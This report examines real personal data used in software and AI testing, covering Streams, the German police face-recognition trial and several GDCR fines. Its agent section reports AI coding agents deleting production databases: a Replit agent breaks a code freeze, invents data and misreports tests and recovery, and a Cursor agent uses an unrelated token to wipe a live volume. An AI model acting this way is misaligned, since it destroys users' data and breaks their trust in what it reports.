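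The number of patients in the tests remains in dispute. Prismall's lawyers relied on the ICO's finding that DeepMind had processed 1.6 million people's data for safety testing, while Google said that the ICO had misunderstood. The Court of Appeal did not settle the question. The higher figure may count all the records that DeepMind's software automatically reformatted and stored, and the lower one the few hundred that clinicians then looked up. The lower figure doesn't help the trust show that using all the data was necessary, because if 300 patients were enough, as Powles and Hodson argued, it is hard to explain why the tests needed the rest.

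The trust's best argument, that admissions are unpredictable, applies to an app in use. During a test lasting three to seven days, staff know which patients they are comparing, so the trust could have sent DeepMind those patients' histories and added newcomers as they arrived. This would have meant extra work and would not have shown whether the app finds the right history when someone arrives unexpectedly. Engineers could have tested that with as many invented patients and histories as they wanted.

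DeepMind held the records for about sixteen months before Streams went live in February 2017, though Hughes said the partners had expected to launch much sooner. In 2016–17 the trust told DeepMind to delete everything from before about November 2014, so the full history was less essential than Powis had suggested.

DeepMind's panel of independent reviewers wanted "a mechanism that allows effective testing without compromising confidential patient information", as quoted by the campaign group medConfidential. For Streams, hospital staff could have done something similar by running the comparison on the hospital's own computers and reporting only the mismatches. The hospital would still have needed to inform the patients and find a legal basis, but 200 to 300 people already under the kidney team's care would have been far easier to inform than 1.6 million, most of whom were not in hospital.

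An AI system would need more real data than Streams did. A trained model's thresholds aren't written down, so a tester cannot invent patients who fall on either side of them, and invented outcomes cannot show whether the model's predictions are right. The real records can sometimes be anonymised. The UK government's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* describes pilots in which staff ran AI products alongside doctors on real but anonymised patient data, and did not use the outputs to make decisions about patients. Anonymised records can't show whether a result appears under the right patient's name, but a clinician already treating those patients can check that using their real names.

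## EGES: German police test face recognition on 4.8 million photos

In 2019 Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (Bundeskriminalamt, BKA) tested four face recognition products on about 4.8 million police photos of some three million people, without their consent. The case for real data is better here than it was for Streams, because face recognition software learns from examples to judge how alike two faces are, and nobody can measure its error rate without running it on many faces of known people.

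### What the BKA tested

The photos come from INPOL-Z, the central police database. Police take them when they formally record somebody during an investigation, so the database also includes people without a conviction. Since 2008, officers have searched it with a system called GES. They submit a picture of an unknown person, the software lists similar faces, and a specialist checks the list.

The BKA set up a project group in 2016 because publications, including one by the US standards institute NIST, suggested that better algorithms existed. The project's German name, shortened to EGES, means roughly "upgrading the BKA's face recognition system". In *Ihr Antrag nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz* (2021), a letter answering a freedom of information request, the BKA wrote that it had wanted to know whether it could and should improve on the results of its existing system, and that it had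 not wanted to rank products.

The Fraunhofer Institute for Computer Graphics Research (IGD), a German applied research institute, ran the comparison. One of the five planned products did not work properly in the test environment. The other four are known only as A to D because the BKA promised their makers anonymity. According to Fraunhofer IGD's *Evaluierung der Erkennungsgenauigkeit am Markt erhältlicher Gesichtsidentifizierungssysteme* (2019), the testers loaded 4,785,142 frontal photos into each product. They then searched with groups of 10,000 photos they had held back. Each of these photos showed a person who also had a different photo in the database. For each search, the software listed the 100 most similar faces. The table gives the share of searches in which the right person was not on the list.

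| Product | Random frontal photos | People with glasses | People with beards | Half-profile photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.29% | 0.34% | 0.62% | 3.03% |
| B | 0.31% | 0.37% | 0.42% | 22.98% |
| C | 3.16% | 3.17% | 3.53% | 3.74% |
| D | 1.15% | 1.10% | 1.76% | 40.21% |

Products B and D did badly on half-profile photos mostly because they could not process many of them at the makers' default settings. Merging the lists from two products led to roughly half as many misses as using the best single product.

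A and B achieved excellent figures, but on an easier task than the one detectives face. Nearly all the searches used photos from the police archive, taken in decent lighting with a cooperative or at least stationary subject. In an investigation, the picture often comes from a surveillance camera. Fraunhofer tried to imitate such pictures by degrading copies of 10,000 archive photos in 16 ways, such as blurring them, shrinking them or stamping text over them. These copies, a modest form of synthetic data, were the closest the test came to camera footage. The BKA supplied no information on sex, so the testers could not check whether the software missed women more often than men.

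### Who had access to the photos

The BKA copied the photos onto computers in a lockable room on its secured premises in Wiesbaden and replaced the police reference numbers in the file names with pseudonyms. This does little to protect people's identities, because their faces are still visible. According to heise online's *Biometric tests with police data*, the BKA told the data protection authority that it had moved the pictures on an encrypted drive, disabled the USB ports afterwards and never connected the computers to the internet or to other police systems. Only the project team could enter the room. The BKA says it later deleted the data permanently.

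Critics say the BKA transferred the photos to Fraunhofer. The BKA says the images never left its control and that Fraunhofer's employees could not inspect them, although those employees were in the room under BKA supervision. Fraunhofer's own account lists what could be seen on photos that none of the four products could process, including tattoos, the backs of heads, fully veiled faces and the soles of shoes, so someone from the BKA or Fraunhofer had looked at those photos.

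These safeguards were far stronger than those for Streams, because the BKA kept its copies in its own building and brought the outside experts there. The legal dispute is about whether the BKA was allowed to use the photos for this purpose.

### Why the size of the database matters

Suppose the software reports a match whenever two photos are similar enough. Its false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly reports as a match. If a search compares one face with N photos, the expected number of false matches is

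N × false match rate

provided that the rate is the same for every comparison. Siblings and repeat photos of one person make that only approximately true. The chance of getting at least one false match is 1 − (1 − rate)ᴺ. With a rate of one in a million:

| Photos in the database | Expected false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 4.8 million | 4.8 | 99% |
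| 7.6 million | 7.6 | 99.95% |

The software would return at least one wrong person in 1 of 100 searches in a pilot on 10,000 photos, and in 99 of 100 searches on the full database. The last row is the current size of the police database, according to *Use of facial recognition for suspect identification rises sharply among German police* (2026), and federal and state criminal investigators ran 313,500 searches in 2025, up from 121,000 the year before.

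BKA investigators don't want to miss a suspect, so they set the similarity threshold at or near zero, and the software always returns a full list, usually of 100 faces. At least 99 of them are wrong if the person has only one photo in the database. In a large database, strangers can push the right face off the list. If one stranger in 1,000 looks more like the search photo than the suspect's own archive photo does, about 10 strangers rank ahead of the suspect in a database of 10,000, and the suspect still makes the list. In a database of 4.8 million, about 4,800 rank ahead, and the search fails.

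So the BKA had good reason to care about size, but that doesn't mean it needed every photo. The false match rate can be measured on far fewer, because each face can be compared with every other one. 10,000 faces make about 50 million pairs, which would produce about 50 false matches at a rate of one in a million. The miss rate can also be estimated on a smaller set, because a place among the top 100 in 4.8 million photos corresponds roughly to a place among the top 10 in a random tenth of them. Testing on 480,000 photos and counting only the first ten results should therefore have given nearly the same figures, with about 2.7 million fewer people involved.

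To work out how many searches it needed, Fraunhofer used a rule of thumb that 30 observed errors pin down an error rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence. For an expected rate of 0.3%, that takes 10,000 searches, more than volunteers could have supplied. The BKA had photographed 147 volunteers over periods of up to nine years, but had only 600 search photos from them. With that few, product A's rate of putting the wrong face first could have been anywhere from about 1% to 4% for the more recent pictures.

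### Would generated faces have worked?

Generated faces would work for measuring search speed in such a test, but they are much less suited to the database's other role. A search took between 0.24 and 0.67 seconds in the three products that recorded the time. Measuring this requires millions of entries, but nobody has to know who is in them.

To measure error rates, the BKA could in principle have kept real photos only of the people it searched for and filled the rest of the database with generated strangers. The result would be right only if those strangers resembled the searched people as often as real strangers do. That depends on very rare resemblances, since the false match rate above comes from only 50 false matches among 50 million pairs. A generator that produced another 50 pairs of lookalikes would double the rate, and a person looking through the 10,000 faces would probably notice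 nothing. A generator that spread its faces too evenly would make the software look safer than it is. The generator would also have to reproduce realistic differences both between people, including siblings, and between photos of the same person, including those caused by ageing and bad lighting.

This arithmetic does not show how large the error is for a particular generator. To find out, a laboratory has to run the same recognition software on generated and real faces and compare the rates at the thresholds the police use. That takes a large set of real faces at least once, though they need not be police photos. Generated faces also would not have included misfiled pictures such as the shoe soles. Before the test began, Fraunhofer removed 1,621 pictures wrongly filed as frontal portraits, and none of the four products could process another 324. Anyone who replaces the existing system will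 have to deal with these files.

### The BKA's changing legal basis

Matthias Marx, a spokesman for the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association, obtained the final report through a freedom of information request and took it to the federal data protection commissioner (BfDI). heise online's *Facial recognition* reports that the BKA first called the project scientific research. The law governing the office permits research on its personal data if anonymised data will not do and the public interest significantly outweighs the interests of the people affected. The BKA had also taken the view that it did not need to involve the commissioner.

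In June 2022 the commissioner doubted that the tests were science and found no legal basis for them, but wrote "I refrain from raising an objection" because lawyers disagreed about the rules. A year later his office, the BfDI, repeated the criticism in *Datenschutz beim Bundeskriminalamt (BKA)* (2023), a reply to Marx. It wrote that using personal data to test IT products was "problematic" and lacked a legal basis. Face images used to identify people are a special category of personal data, so the police needed either a statute or the consent of the people in the photos.

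The BKA now relies on the GDPR to justify the tests. According to heise online's *BKA on software tests with millions of police photos*, it cites a legal obligation, a substantial public interest and its duty under German law to keep its data processing secure. This argument depends on treating software testing as separate from police work, which the GDPR does not normally cover. Mark Zöller, a professor of criminal law in Munich, disagrees. He says security authorities must follow the statutes written for them and cannot fall back on general data protection law.

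The commissioner's office has since moved closer to the BKA's position. Its spokesperson, Wenke Kant, told heise online that police authorities may test on the basis of the GDPR, that data protection law requires accurate systems, and that citing the wrong legal basis does not necessarily make the processing unlawful. She also called the legal situation unsatisfactory and asked for a specific law. The office's new position is hard to reconcile with the 2023 letter. The BKA's present argument is weakest on necessity. A duty to run accurate software is a good reason to test it, but does not explain why the test needed photos of three million people. The UK regulator found the same gap in the Streams case.

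### The lawsuit in Wiesbaden

In September 2025 Janik Besendorf, an IT security expert, sued the BKA at the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden with the CCC's support. Police photographed him in 2018 after he was accused of trespassing, and the photo went into INPOL-Z. He argues that the BKA unlawfully processed his biometric data and presumably passed it on to third parties. An earlier complaint to the data protection commissioner failed. He has not yet asked the BKA to delete his photos, because that could destroy evidence.

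No ruling had become public by early December 2026. If the court reaches the main question, it will have to decide whether an authority may test software on records it collected for another purpose. The English courts never decided this question about Streams.

### A law that would allow it

The federal government wants to settle the matter for the future. On 26 May 2026 it sent parliament a bill on digital police powers, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026). A new clause would let the BKA use personal data it already holds to develop, check, change or train IT products, including self-learning systems. The main conditions are these:

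- The BKA must need the data for its tasks, "in particular" because it requires unaltered data, or because removing or coding the identities is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.
- It may not train products on data from the most intrusive kinds of surveillance, such as bugging a home.
- It has to protect the data from unauthorised access and make sure that no discriminatory algorithms develop.
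- It may pass the data to other authorities and private companies, including some abroad, if the people who receive it are officials or bound to secrecy and use it only for this purpose.

EGES would probably have met these conditions, since a face recognition test needs unaltered faces. The BKA could even have given the photos to Fraunhofer. The words "in particular" show that the two reasons are examples, so the BKA could rely on others. The clause does not mention synthetic data, which EU rules on AI development give priority over personal data in some situations.

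Fifteen organisations, including the CCC, Amnesty International and AlgorithmWatch, had objected to an earlier draft in *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme im Rahmen der Verbändebeteiligung* (2026). Police files also hold data on witnesses and on people whose phones were near a crime scene. The organisations point out that the authorities would decide when anonymising is too much effort, and could then use real data even where the training did not need it. They also warn that outsiders can sometimes extract training data from a finished model, so a person's data could remain recoverable after its deletion date. The government kept the exception for excessive effort in the bill.

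The Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, raised no objections on 12 June (Bundesrat, 2026). The Bundestag held its first debate on 8 July (dpa-AFX, 2026), when the clause was still a proposal.

State police forces work under their own laws. *KI für alle* (Jennissen, 2026) describes how many states are also expanding police powers, with AI at the centre. Bavaria's criminal police tested analysis software from the US company Palantir on real people's data before the law was settled, and ended the tests after sharp criticism from the state's data protection commissioner.

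## Replit and SaaStr: an AI coding agent with access to a live database

In July 2025 an AI agent deleted the records it was working with, a different problem from the disputes about Streams and the German police photos, which were about whether an organisation could use people's records for testing. Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a browser-based service whose AI agent writes and runs code from plain-language instructions, a practice often called vibe coding. Lemkin is an investor who founded SaaStr, an online community for people who run software companies.

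### Nine days of building

Lemkin was impressed at first. His 12 July SaaStr post, *Vibe coding is the future*, describes a prototype that took a few hours and a "Deploy" button that put it online straight away. For his second project he wanted an app that people would pay for, and after two and a half days he thought he was at most 10% done. SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer* describes the planned app as a matchmaking platform for founders and senior managers, drawing on SaaStr's contacts.

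The trouble started on 18 July. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin accused the agent of hiding bugs behind fake data and fake reports, and of misreporting a unit test (an automatic check of one small part of a program). He had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. Companies usually enforce a freeze by blocking new releases, but Lemkin could only tell the agent in the chat to change nothing without his permission.

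The agent then ran commands on the database anyway and deleted its contents, which by the agent's count were records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It also told Lemkin that he could not recover the data, claiming that Replit's rollback did not cover databases and that every earlier version was gone. On 19 July he tried the rollback, and it worked.

Lemkin also complained that the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. The agent probably did not invent them to fill the emptied tables, since The Register lists them as a separate error and Lemkin's complaints about fake data came before the deletion. However, SaaStr's *The brutal truth about "vibe coding" your way to production* mentions "replacement data", which suggests that it did.

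### How much comes from the agent itself

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on 20 July, writing that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database", according to NDTV, an Indian news outlet. He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

Much of the rest, including the number of deleted records, comes from the agent's own messages, as Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* shows. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" on seeing empty query results, that it had destroyed months of work, and that the damage rated 95 out of 100. A language model can produce a plausible explanation on request whether or not it matches what the program did, so the claim of panic deserves no more trust than the agent's claims about lost work and recovery. The statement about recovery was wrong,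 and "months of work" is doubtful at best because Lemkin had been building for about nine days.

The server's command log would show what the agent ran and whether the tables really looked empty beforehand. But Lemkin did not publish his prompts or the full sequence of events, as the technology news site The Stack complained. The Stack also thought "production" was too grand a word for a quickly built pet project. That criticism is reasonable, because Lemkin later wrote that the app had never launched. No customers were relying on the app when the records disappeared, although the records seem to have described real people and companies.

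### One database for building and for use

Until that month, Replit apps had "a single database for both development and live customer data", according to Replit's announcement, as reproduced by the news aggregator PulseAugur. Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that sharing one database kept changes simple. If the agent added a column for job titles while building, the published app had it at once. With two databases, someone has to repeat the change on the live one without damaging existing records.

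When a user pressed "Deploy", the app went online but its data stayed in the database where the agent was still working, so the permission that let the agent create a test table also let it delete every customer record. In its account of the incident, SaaStr admits that it never imagined the preview and the live app would share a database. In *Development Database?*, a thread on Replit's forum, another user asks why Replit has started to label a database "Development" when it holds real users' live data.

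### What Replit changed

Replit launched separate databases on 22 July, at first as a trial version for new apps, according to Plushcap (2025), a site that summarises company blogs. On 1 August, Replit (2025) announced that the agent could consult the company's documentation. Replit later added a planning mode, in which the agent discusses the work without changing any code.

| Change | What it prevents | What can still happen |
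|---|---|---|
| Separate development and production databases | The agent changes or deletes live records while building | An update that the user approves removes live data |
| Restoring the live database to an earlier moment | A deletion becomes permanent | The user notices too late, or loses newer records by going back |
| Planning mode | The agent changes code when the user only wants to talk | The agent ignores a freeze once it is back in building mode |
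| Access to the documentation | The agent gives wrong advice because it lacks the facts | The agent gives wrong advice anyway |

Separation is the most important of these because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. Under Replit's current rules, set out in *Development and production*, the agent cannot modify the live database. When the user publishes an update, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to the live one. It warns about changes that could remove data, lets the user try them on a copy, and waits for approval. A careless user can still lose data, for example by renaming a column without confirming that it is a rename.

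Before the incident, Neon, which supplied Replit's databases, typically kept up to seven days of changes and could restore a database to any point in that period, but neither Lemkin nor the agent knew this. Replit's *Data recovery* now lists seven days of history for live databases on the cheaper paid plan and 28 days on the others. Users have to start this recovery separately because, according to Replit, the ordinary rollback button does not restore the live database.

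Some customers disliked the separation. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a forum user calls it "a little annoying" during intensive development and asks for the old arrangement back. Another suggests connecting the live app to the development database, which would recreate Lemkin's setup. The same wish for speed leads other teams to copy production data.

### A Cursor agent deletes PocketOS's database

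PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted its production database, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The agent ran in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the events the next day in a post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy used for testing, when a login failed. It searched for another way in and found a token, a key that lets a program control an outside service, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses at Railway, the company that hosted its systems. The agent used it to delete the volume, or storage, that held the live database.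 Railway didn't ask for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

The evidence is better here than in Lemkin's case because both companies published the command and agree about the token. But the only evidence that the agent thought the deletion would affect just staging is its written "confession."

The consequences were also worse. On the Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of their bookings. The most recent backup PocketOS could reach was three months old. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payments, calendars and e-mails. Firms that had signed up since that backup were still being billed, but their accounts were missing from the restored database.

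Railway then recovered all the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab writes that the company keeps extra backups at another site in case of disasters, and that the ordinary backups only looked unavailable. Crane had written that the ordinary backups were gone and that every Railway token had unlimited power. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process of creating a token did not make the choice obvious. A token that PocketOS needed for web addresses could delete its customers' data.

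Railway's protection against this kind of mistake did not cover the agent's route. Someone who deleted a volume by hand on the website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same command sent by a program took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume this way on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* that the deletion was permanent, as the documentation stated. Railway extended the 48 hours to commands from programs only after the PocketOS incident, eleven days later. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* noted that Cursor and Anthropic had not made similar statements.

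The delay does not help if someone deletes tables inside a database and leaves the volume in place. When a customer who had done this asked for the same recovery as PocketOS, Railway's staff said the two situations were very different (*accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes continuous backups in separate storage for such cases and advises customers to practise restoring them.

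PocketOS already had the separation that Replit introduced after Lemkin's trial, but the separation failed because the agent could reach a key to production. At Replit, the platform had connected the agent to the only database. In both cases the customer had written rules against destructive actions and the agent broke them. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, although it is unclear whether they were about the freeze or the fictional people. Crane seems right that rules in a prompt are advice to a model, and that the systems that carry out its commands have to enforce the limits.

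### Loss, corruption and disclosure

Nobody has reported that an outsider obtained the records in either deletion. The harm was loss and, in Lemkin's case, also corruption, because the agent invented data. The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach covers destruction, loss and alteration as well as unauthorised disclosure, but loss and disclosure need different remedies. A backup can restore lost records but cannot undo their disclosure. Masking protects people if their records are disclosed, but a car rental firm cannot mask its live bookings because it needs to know who is collecting each car.

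Corruption can be harder to repair than deletion because it takes longer to notice. Another of SaaStr's apps, a company valuation calculator, had a rounding error that made some results wrong by 37%, and Lemkin took three weeks to find it. If a similar fault had been writing wrong values into a customer database, seven days of history would not have reached back far enough. With 28 days, the company could have restored the last correct version, but it would have lost three weeks of genuine new entries unless someone merged them by hand. Invented people among real contacts cause a similar problem, because someone has to check every row to find out who is real.

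Lemkin also wrote in SaaStr's later account that the login system of his first, unlaunched app had "leaked data", but he did not say whose data it was or who saw it.

### What invented records would have prevented

Developers often fill a new database with a seed, a set of made-up records that a script can reload at any time. Lemkin could have built his search pages, profiles and filters on 1,206 invented executives. If the agent had deleted them, he could have reloaded them in a few minutes. He would have needed real profiles only to judge whether the suggested matches made sense, since nobody can tell whether two invented people should meet.

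The seed data would have protected Lemkin only until launch. Once real users sign up, a shared database contains both their data and the seed data, and the agent can delete both. The seed data needs its own database, and the agent must not have a login to the production database.

Seed data in staging would not have protected PocketOS either, because the agent's command went straight to the production volume. Only limits on access could have stopped it, such as restricting the token to web addresses or keeping production keys off the computer where the agent worked. Backups under a separate account and a delay before deletion would have limited the damage.

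The telecom company described at the beginning could let an agent build its billing assistant with invented customer data, without access to the live system. In the pilot, the assistant needs real invoices, and a read-only login would stop it from deleting them but not from disclosing them. Similarly, Replit's agent can now view live data for most apps through a read-only copy. It can no longer delete those records, but whatever it reads still passes through a language model.

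## Four GDPR fines for testing or building on copied personal data

Regulators in Hungary, Norway, Italy and France have each fined an organisation for testing or building software with copies of personal data. Only the Italian case, in the city of Trento, concerned AI. The Hungarian company was repairing a server, the Norwegian organisation was moving a database to the cloud, and the French regulator fined a supplier of marketing software. These three cases still matter to AI teams because the GDPR covers how organisations handle personal data, whatever software they are working on.

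### Digi: a test copy that nobody deleted

Digi is one of Hungary's main internet and television providers. In April 2018, after a server fault, it copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a test database to run tests and correct errors. Staff finished the work but forgot to delete the copy, which outsiders could reach through a weakness in the company's website. On 23 September 2019 an ethical hacker (someone who looks for security holes to report them) told Digi that they had accessed data on some 322,000 people, and sent a row from the test database as proof. Digi closed the hole, deleted the copy, offered the hacker a reward and, on 25 September, reported the breach to the Hungarian regulator, the NAIH. This account comes from *Arrêt de la Cour* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in the lawsuit that followed.

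In May 2020 the NAIH fined Digi 100 million forints (about €260,000), the highest data protection fine in Hungary at the time. It found that Digi had breached the purpose limitation and storage limitation principles in Article 5 of the GDPR by keeping identifiable records for almost 18 months when the copy no longer served any purpose. It also ordered Digi to check all its other databases.

Digi went to court in Budapest. The judges asked the Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts, whether a company may copy customer data into a separate database in this way and how long it may keep the copy.

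The Court of Justice held that copying existing data into a new database is further processing, so the new purpose must be the same as the original one or compatible with it. Digi said it had only wanted to keep subscriber data accessible until the errors were fixed, which would have been the original purpose. The NAIH said the purpose was testing, and the Court accepted this because the Budapest judges had described it that way. The Court then considered the five compatibility criteria in Article 6(4), which include the safeguards for the data and together require a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between the two purposes. Testing and error correction had such a link to the subscription contracts, because errors in the subscriber database could harm the service customers were paying for. Customers could also reasonably expect this use of their data.

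Keeping the copy could still be unlawful, because processing that starts out lawful can become unlawful once the company no longer needs the data. A company may keep a test copy only as long as the tests and corrections require. Digi argued that it had left the data there by accident, but the Court considered this irrelevant.

According to Halász's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the case took another eight months. In March 2023 the Budapest court cleared Digi of breaching purpose limitation, upheld the finding on storage limitation and told the NAIH to reconsider the fine. Hungary's supreme court refused a further appeal on 20 June, and two days later the NAIH set the new fine at 80 million forints (about €208,000), only a fifth less than the original. Its reasons mostly concerned security. The website's software had a vulnerability that had been known for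 nine years and could be fixed, Digi had not tested the site for weaknesses, and the data was not adequately encrypted.

Those failings also make the Budapest court's reasoning on purpose limitation look generous to Digi. According to Halász, the court treated the criteria in Article 6(4) as examples and thought that meeting even one might be enough. But safeguards are one of the criteria, and the Court of Justice had expressly left it to the national judges to check whether Digi had any. Poorly encrypted data behind a nine-year-old vulnerability is hard to describe as safeguarded. A company that cites Digi to justify its own test copy should be ready to address all five criteria.

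The judgment helps some AI teams more than others. If the telecom company copies Tomás Ferreira's invoices to find out why it charged him twice, it is in a similar position to Digi in April 2018. The churn model is less closely tied to the contract, because customers get a working phone line whether or not the company can predict who will leave. The company may still be able to show that training the model is compatible with billing customers, but it needs arguments other than the one that worked for Digi.

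### The Norwegian Confederation of Sport: 3.2 million people in a cloud test

Norway applies the GDPR although it is not in the EU. In 2019 the Norwegian Confederation of Sport (NIF), the umbrella organisation for sports clubs, was testing how to move a database from its own servers to the cloud. An error in the test exposed the personal data of 3.2 million people, more than half the population, at a public internet address for 87 days. The data included names, dates of birth, addresses, phone numbers, e-mail addresses and club memberships, and 486,447 of the people were children aged 3 to 17. Norway's National Cyber Security Centre noticed and alerted NIF, which reported the incident to the data protection authority on 20 December 2019. As far as the authority knows, nobody misused the data.

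According to the regulator's announcement, republished as the EDPB's *Norwegian DPA* (2021), NIF started testing without an adequate risk assessment or specific procedures to keep the data safe. It also had no legal basis for testing with this data, because the test did not need it. The regulator thought synthetic data, or at least far fewer real records, would have been enough. It found breaches of the Article 5 principles of lawfulness, data minimisation and confidentiality.

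The regulator's director, Bjørn Erik Thon, stressed that organisations must test thoroughly before launch, and said this is why real data is a bad choice. Tests are meant to reveal faults, including security holes, so any data in the system during a test is at greater risk. Thon recommended invented records, "so-called Donald Duck data".

The regulator first announced a fine of €250,000. NIF accepted the description of events but objected to the amount, and the regulator halved it to €125,000 after learning more about the organisation and its finances.

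### Do the two decisions conflict?

The two decisions seem to conflict. The Court of Justice did not object to a test database containing a third of a company's private customers, while the Norwegian regulator held that NIF's test on a membership database had no legal basis. Under Recital 50, part of the GDPR's explanatory introduction, an organisation that reuses data for a compatible purpose needs no legal basis beyond the one that allowed it to collect the data. If testing a membership database is as closely linked to running a sports organisation as testing a subscriber database is to running an internet provider, then NIF already had a legal basis for its test.

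Most of the conflict disappears when the purpose of a test is separated from the data used in it. The Court of Justice of the European Union stressed that the principles in Article 5 apply cumulatively. It also noted that data minimisation and every legal basis except consent require the processing to be necessary. So an organisation can have a good reason to test and still use too many records. The Court did not have to decide whether Digi needed data on a third of its customers, because the two questions from Budapest were about purpose and storage. The Norwegian regulator did examine how much data the test needed, and its answer is compatible with the judgment.

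The two tests also called for different data. Digi was looking for the errors behind a fault that had already happened, and if some of those errors were in the subscriber records, invented records would not have contained them. NIF wanted to know whether a database would work on another organisation's computers. It could have used 3.2 million rows of invented members to check whether all the tables arrived, how long the transfer took, and whether strangers on the internet could open the copy.

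NIF had to move all the records at some point, so it could have tested with invented data until the cloud environment was secure, then transferred the real database once and kept the old one running until it had dealt with any failures. Testing on real records can reveal odd old entries that would break a transfer, but a sample of 32,000 members, 1% of the total, has only about a 27% chance of containing an oddity that occurs once in 100,000 records.

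After the Digi judgment, the finding that NIF used too much data still looks sound, but the finding that it had no legal basis is more doubtful. The Norwegian regulator decided the case 16 months before the judgment, so it could not have taken Digi into account. The doubt makes little difference to an organisation planning a test, because using more data than necessary is unlawful either way.

### The Spanish regulator's advice

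The AEPD advises organisations to avoid personal data in development, pre-production and other test environments where possible. It notes that synthetic data often, but not always, makes this possible, and that some tools for generating it are free. If a team strictly needs real data, it should document why in an analysis of necessity and proportionality.

For the details, the AEPD quotes guidelines that the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, wrote for those institutions:

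- Teams should use artificial test data, or data derived from real records that keeps their structure but contains no actual personal data.
- If a careful analysis shows that generated data can't give enough assurance, the organisation takes a documented decision on which real data to use, as little as possible, and on extra safeguards.
- Real data from the special categories, such as health records, requires the explicit consent of the people concerned.
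- When staff need personal data to fix a bug in a running system, the controller has to authorise it, only people who need the data may see it, and the organisation keeps a record of the authorisation and of what they did.

This is stricter than the law in places. The supervisor advises avoiding real data because "such data cannot be used for purposes for which it was not collected", but the Court of Justice has since allowed such use if the new purpose is compatible with the original one. The GDPR also allows organisations to process special categories of data on grounds other than consent. Under the supervisor's rule, the Royal Free would have needed the explicit consent of every patient whose records it used in the Streams tests.

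The quoted advice does not mention a deletion date, which Digi lacked. An engineer who creates a test copy can record on the same day who will delete it and when. If Digi had done this in 2018, the hacker would have found only the newsletter database, which had the same weakness.

### Mobius Solutions: a supplier that kept its client's data

Mobius Solutions, an Israeli company that trades as Optimove, sells software for personalised advertising campaigns. From December 2016 to December 2020 it worked for the French music streaming service Deezer, sorting users into groups by their characteristics and listening habits. Deezer was the controller and Mobius the processor. In November 2022 Deezer told the French regulator that its users' data was on the dark web and that its former supplier was probably the source.

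The investigators found that three Mobius employees had copied Deezer's user data from production to a non-production environment in April 2019. The data was not anonymised and was stored with data from other clients. Mobius kept it after the contract ended and deleted it only on 1 October 2023, almost a year after Deezer reported the breach. According to PPC Land's *French regulator fines Israeli marketing platform €1M for processor violations*, the breach affected 46.9 million Deezer users, 9.8 million of them in France. The stolen fields included dates of birth, payment totals, favourite artists and the number of times a user had pressed pause.

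In December 2025 the CNIL fined Mobius, a data processor, €1 million for three breaches (*Data breach*, 2025). Mobius kept a copy of its client's data after its services ended, although Article 28(3)(g) requires a processor to delete or return it. It used the data to improve its own product, although Article 29 allows a processor to use data only on the client's instructions. It also failed to keep the record of processing activities that Article 30 requires.

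Mobius said its employees had made the copy without its knowledge, but also argued that the copy could count as part of performing the contract, since a better product would benefit Deezer too. The CNIL replied that the company was responsible for its employees and that no clause in the contract allowed this use. PPC Land reports that the second defence may have hurt Mobius's case, because the regulator took it as a sign that the company might have breached Article 29 deliberately.

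AI played no part in the case, but a supplier of AI systems has an even stronger reason to do what Mobius did, because it can use its clients' data to improve its models. If the telecom company hires a supplier to run its billing assistant, the supplier will be tempted to fine-tune the next version on Tomás Ferreira's message and thousands of others. Under Article 29, it may do so only if the telecom company instructs it to, even if every client would get a better assistant. The telecom company also needs its own legal basis for that use. When the contract ends, it should ask the supplier to confirm that its data has been deleted from test servers as well as the live system.

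Mobius has no office in the EU, but the CNIL applied the GDPR because the company had monitored the behaviour of people there. Inside Privacy points out that the decision does not explain how France will collect the fine.

### Trento: AI research on street recordings

On 11 January 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined the city of Trento €50,000 over two EU-funded research projects. According to Statewatch's *Italy*, one project, MARVEL, combined footage from the city's existing security cameras with sound from street microphones and analysed both with AI to detect events that might endanger the public. The other, PROTECTOR, combined camera footage with hateful posts and comments from social media to identify threats to places of worship. In the Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *Artificial Intelligence for Urban Security*, one of the research partners described the city as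 "a large open-air laboratory".

Accounts differ on what the recordings were for. *Verso una città smart e dispotica* (Caso, 2024), a commentary on the decision, gives their purpose as training AI software. *Italian Data Regulator Slams EU-Funded AI Projects* (Asokan, 2024) reports that the researchers trained the systems on public datasets. Both may be true, because a team can start with public datasets and then adjust a model to its own cameras. The Comune di Trento, the city administration, announced on its project page that some data would be used to train and continuously improve the algorithms during the experimental phase.

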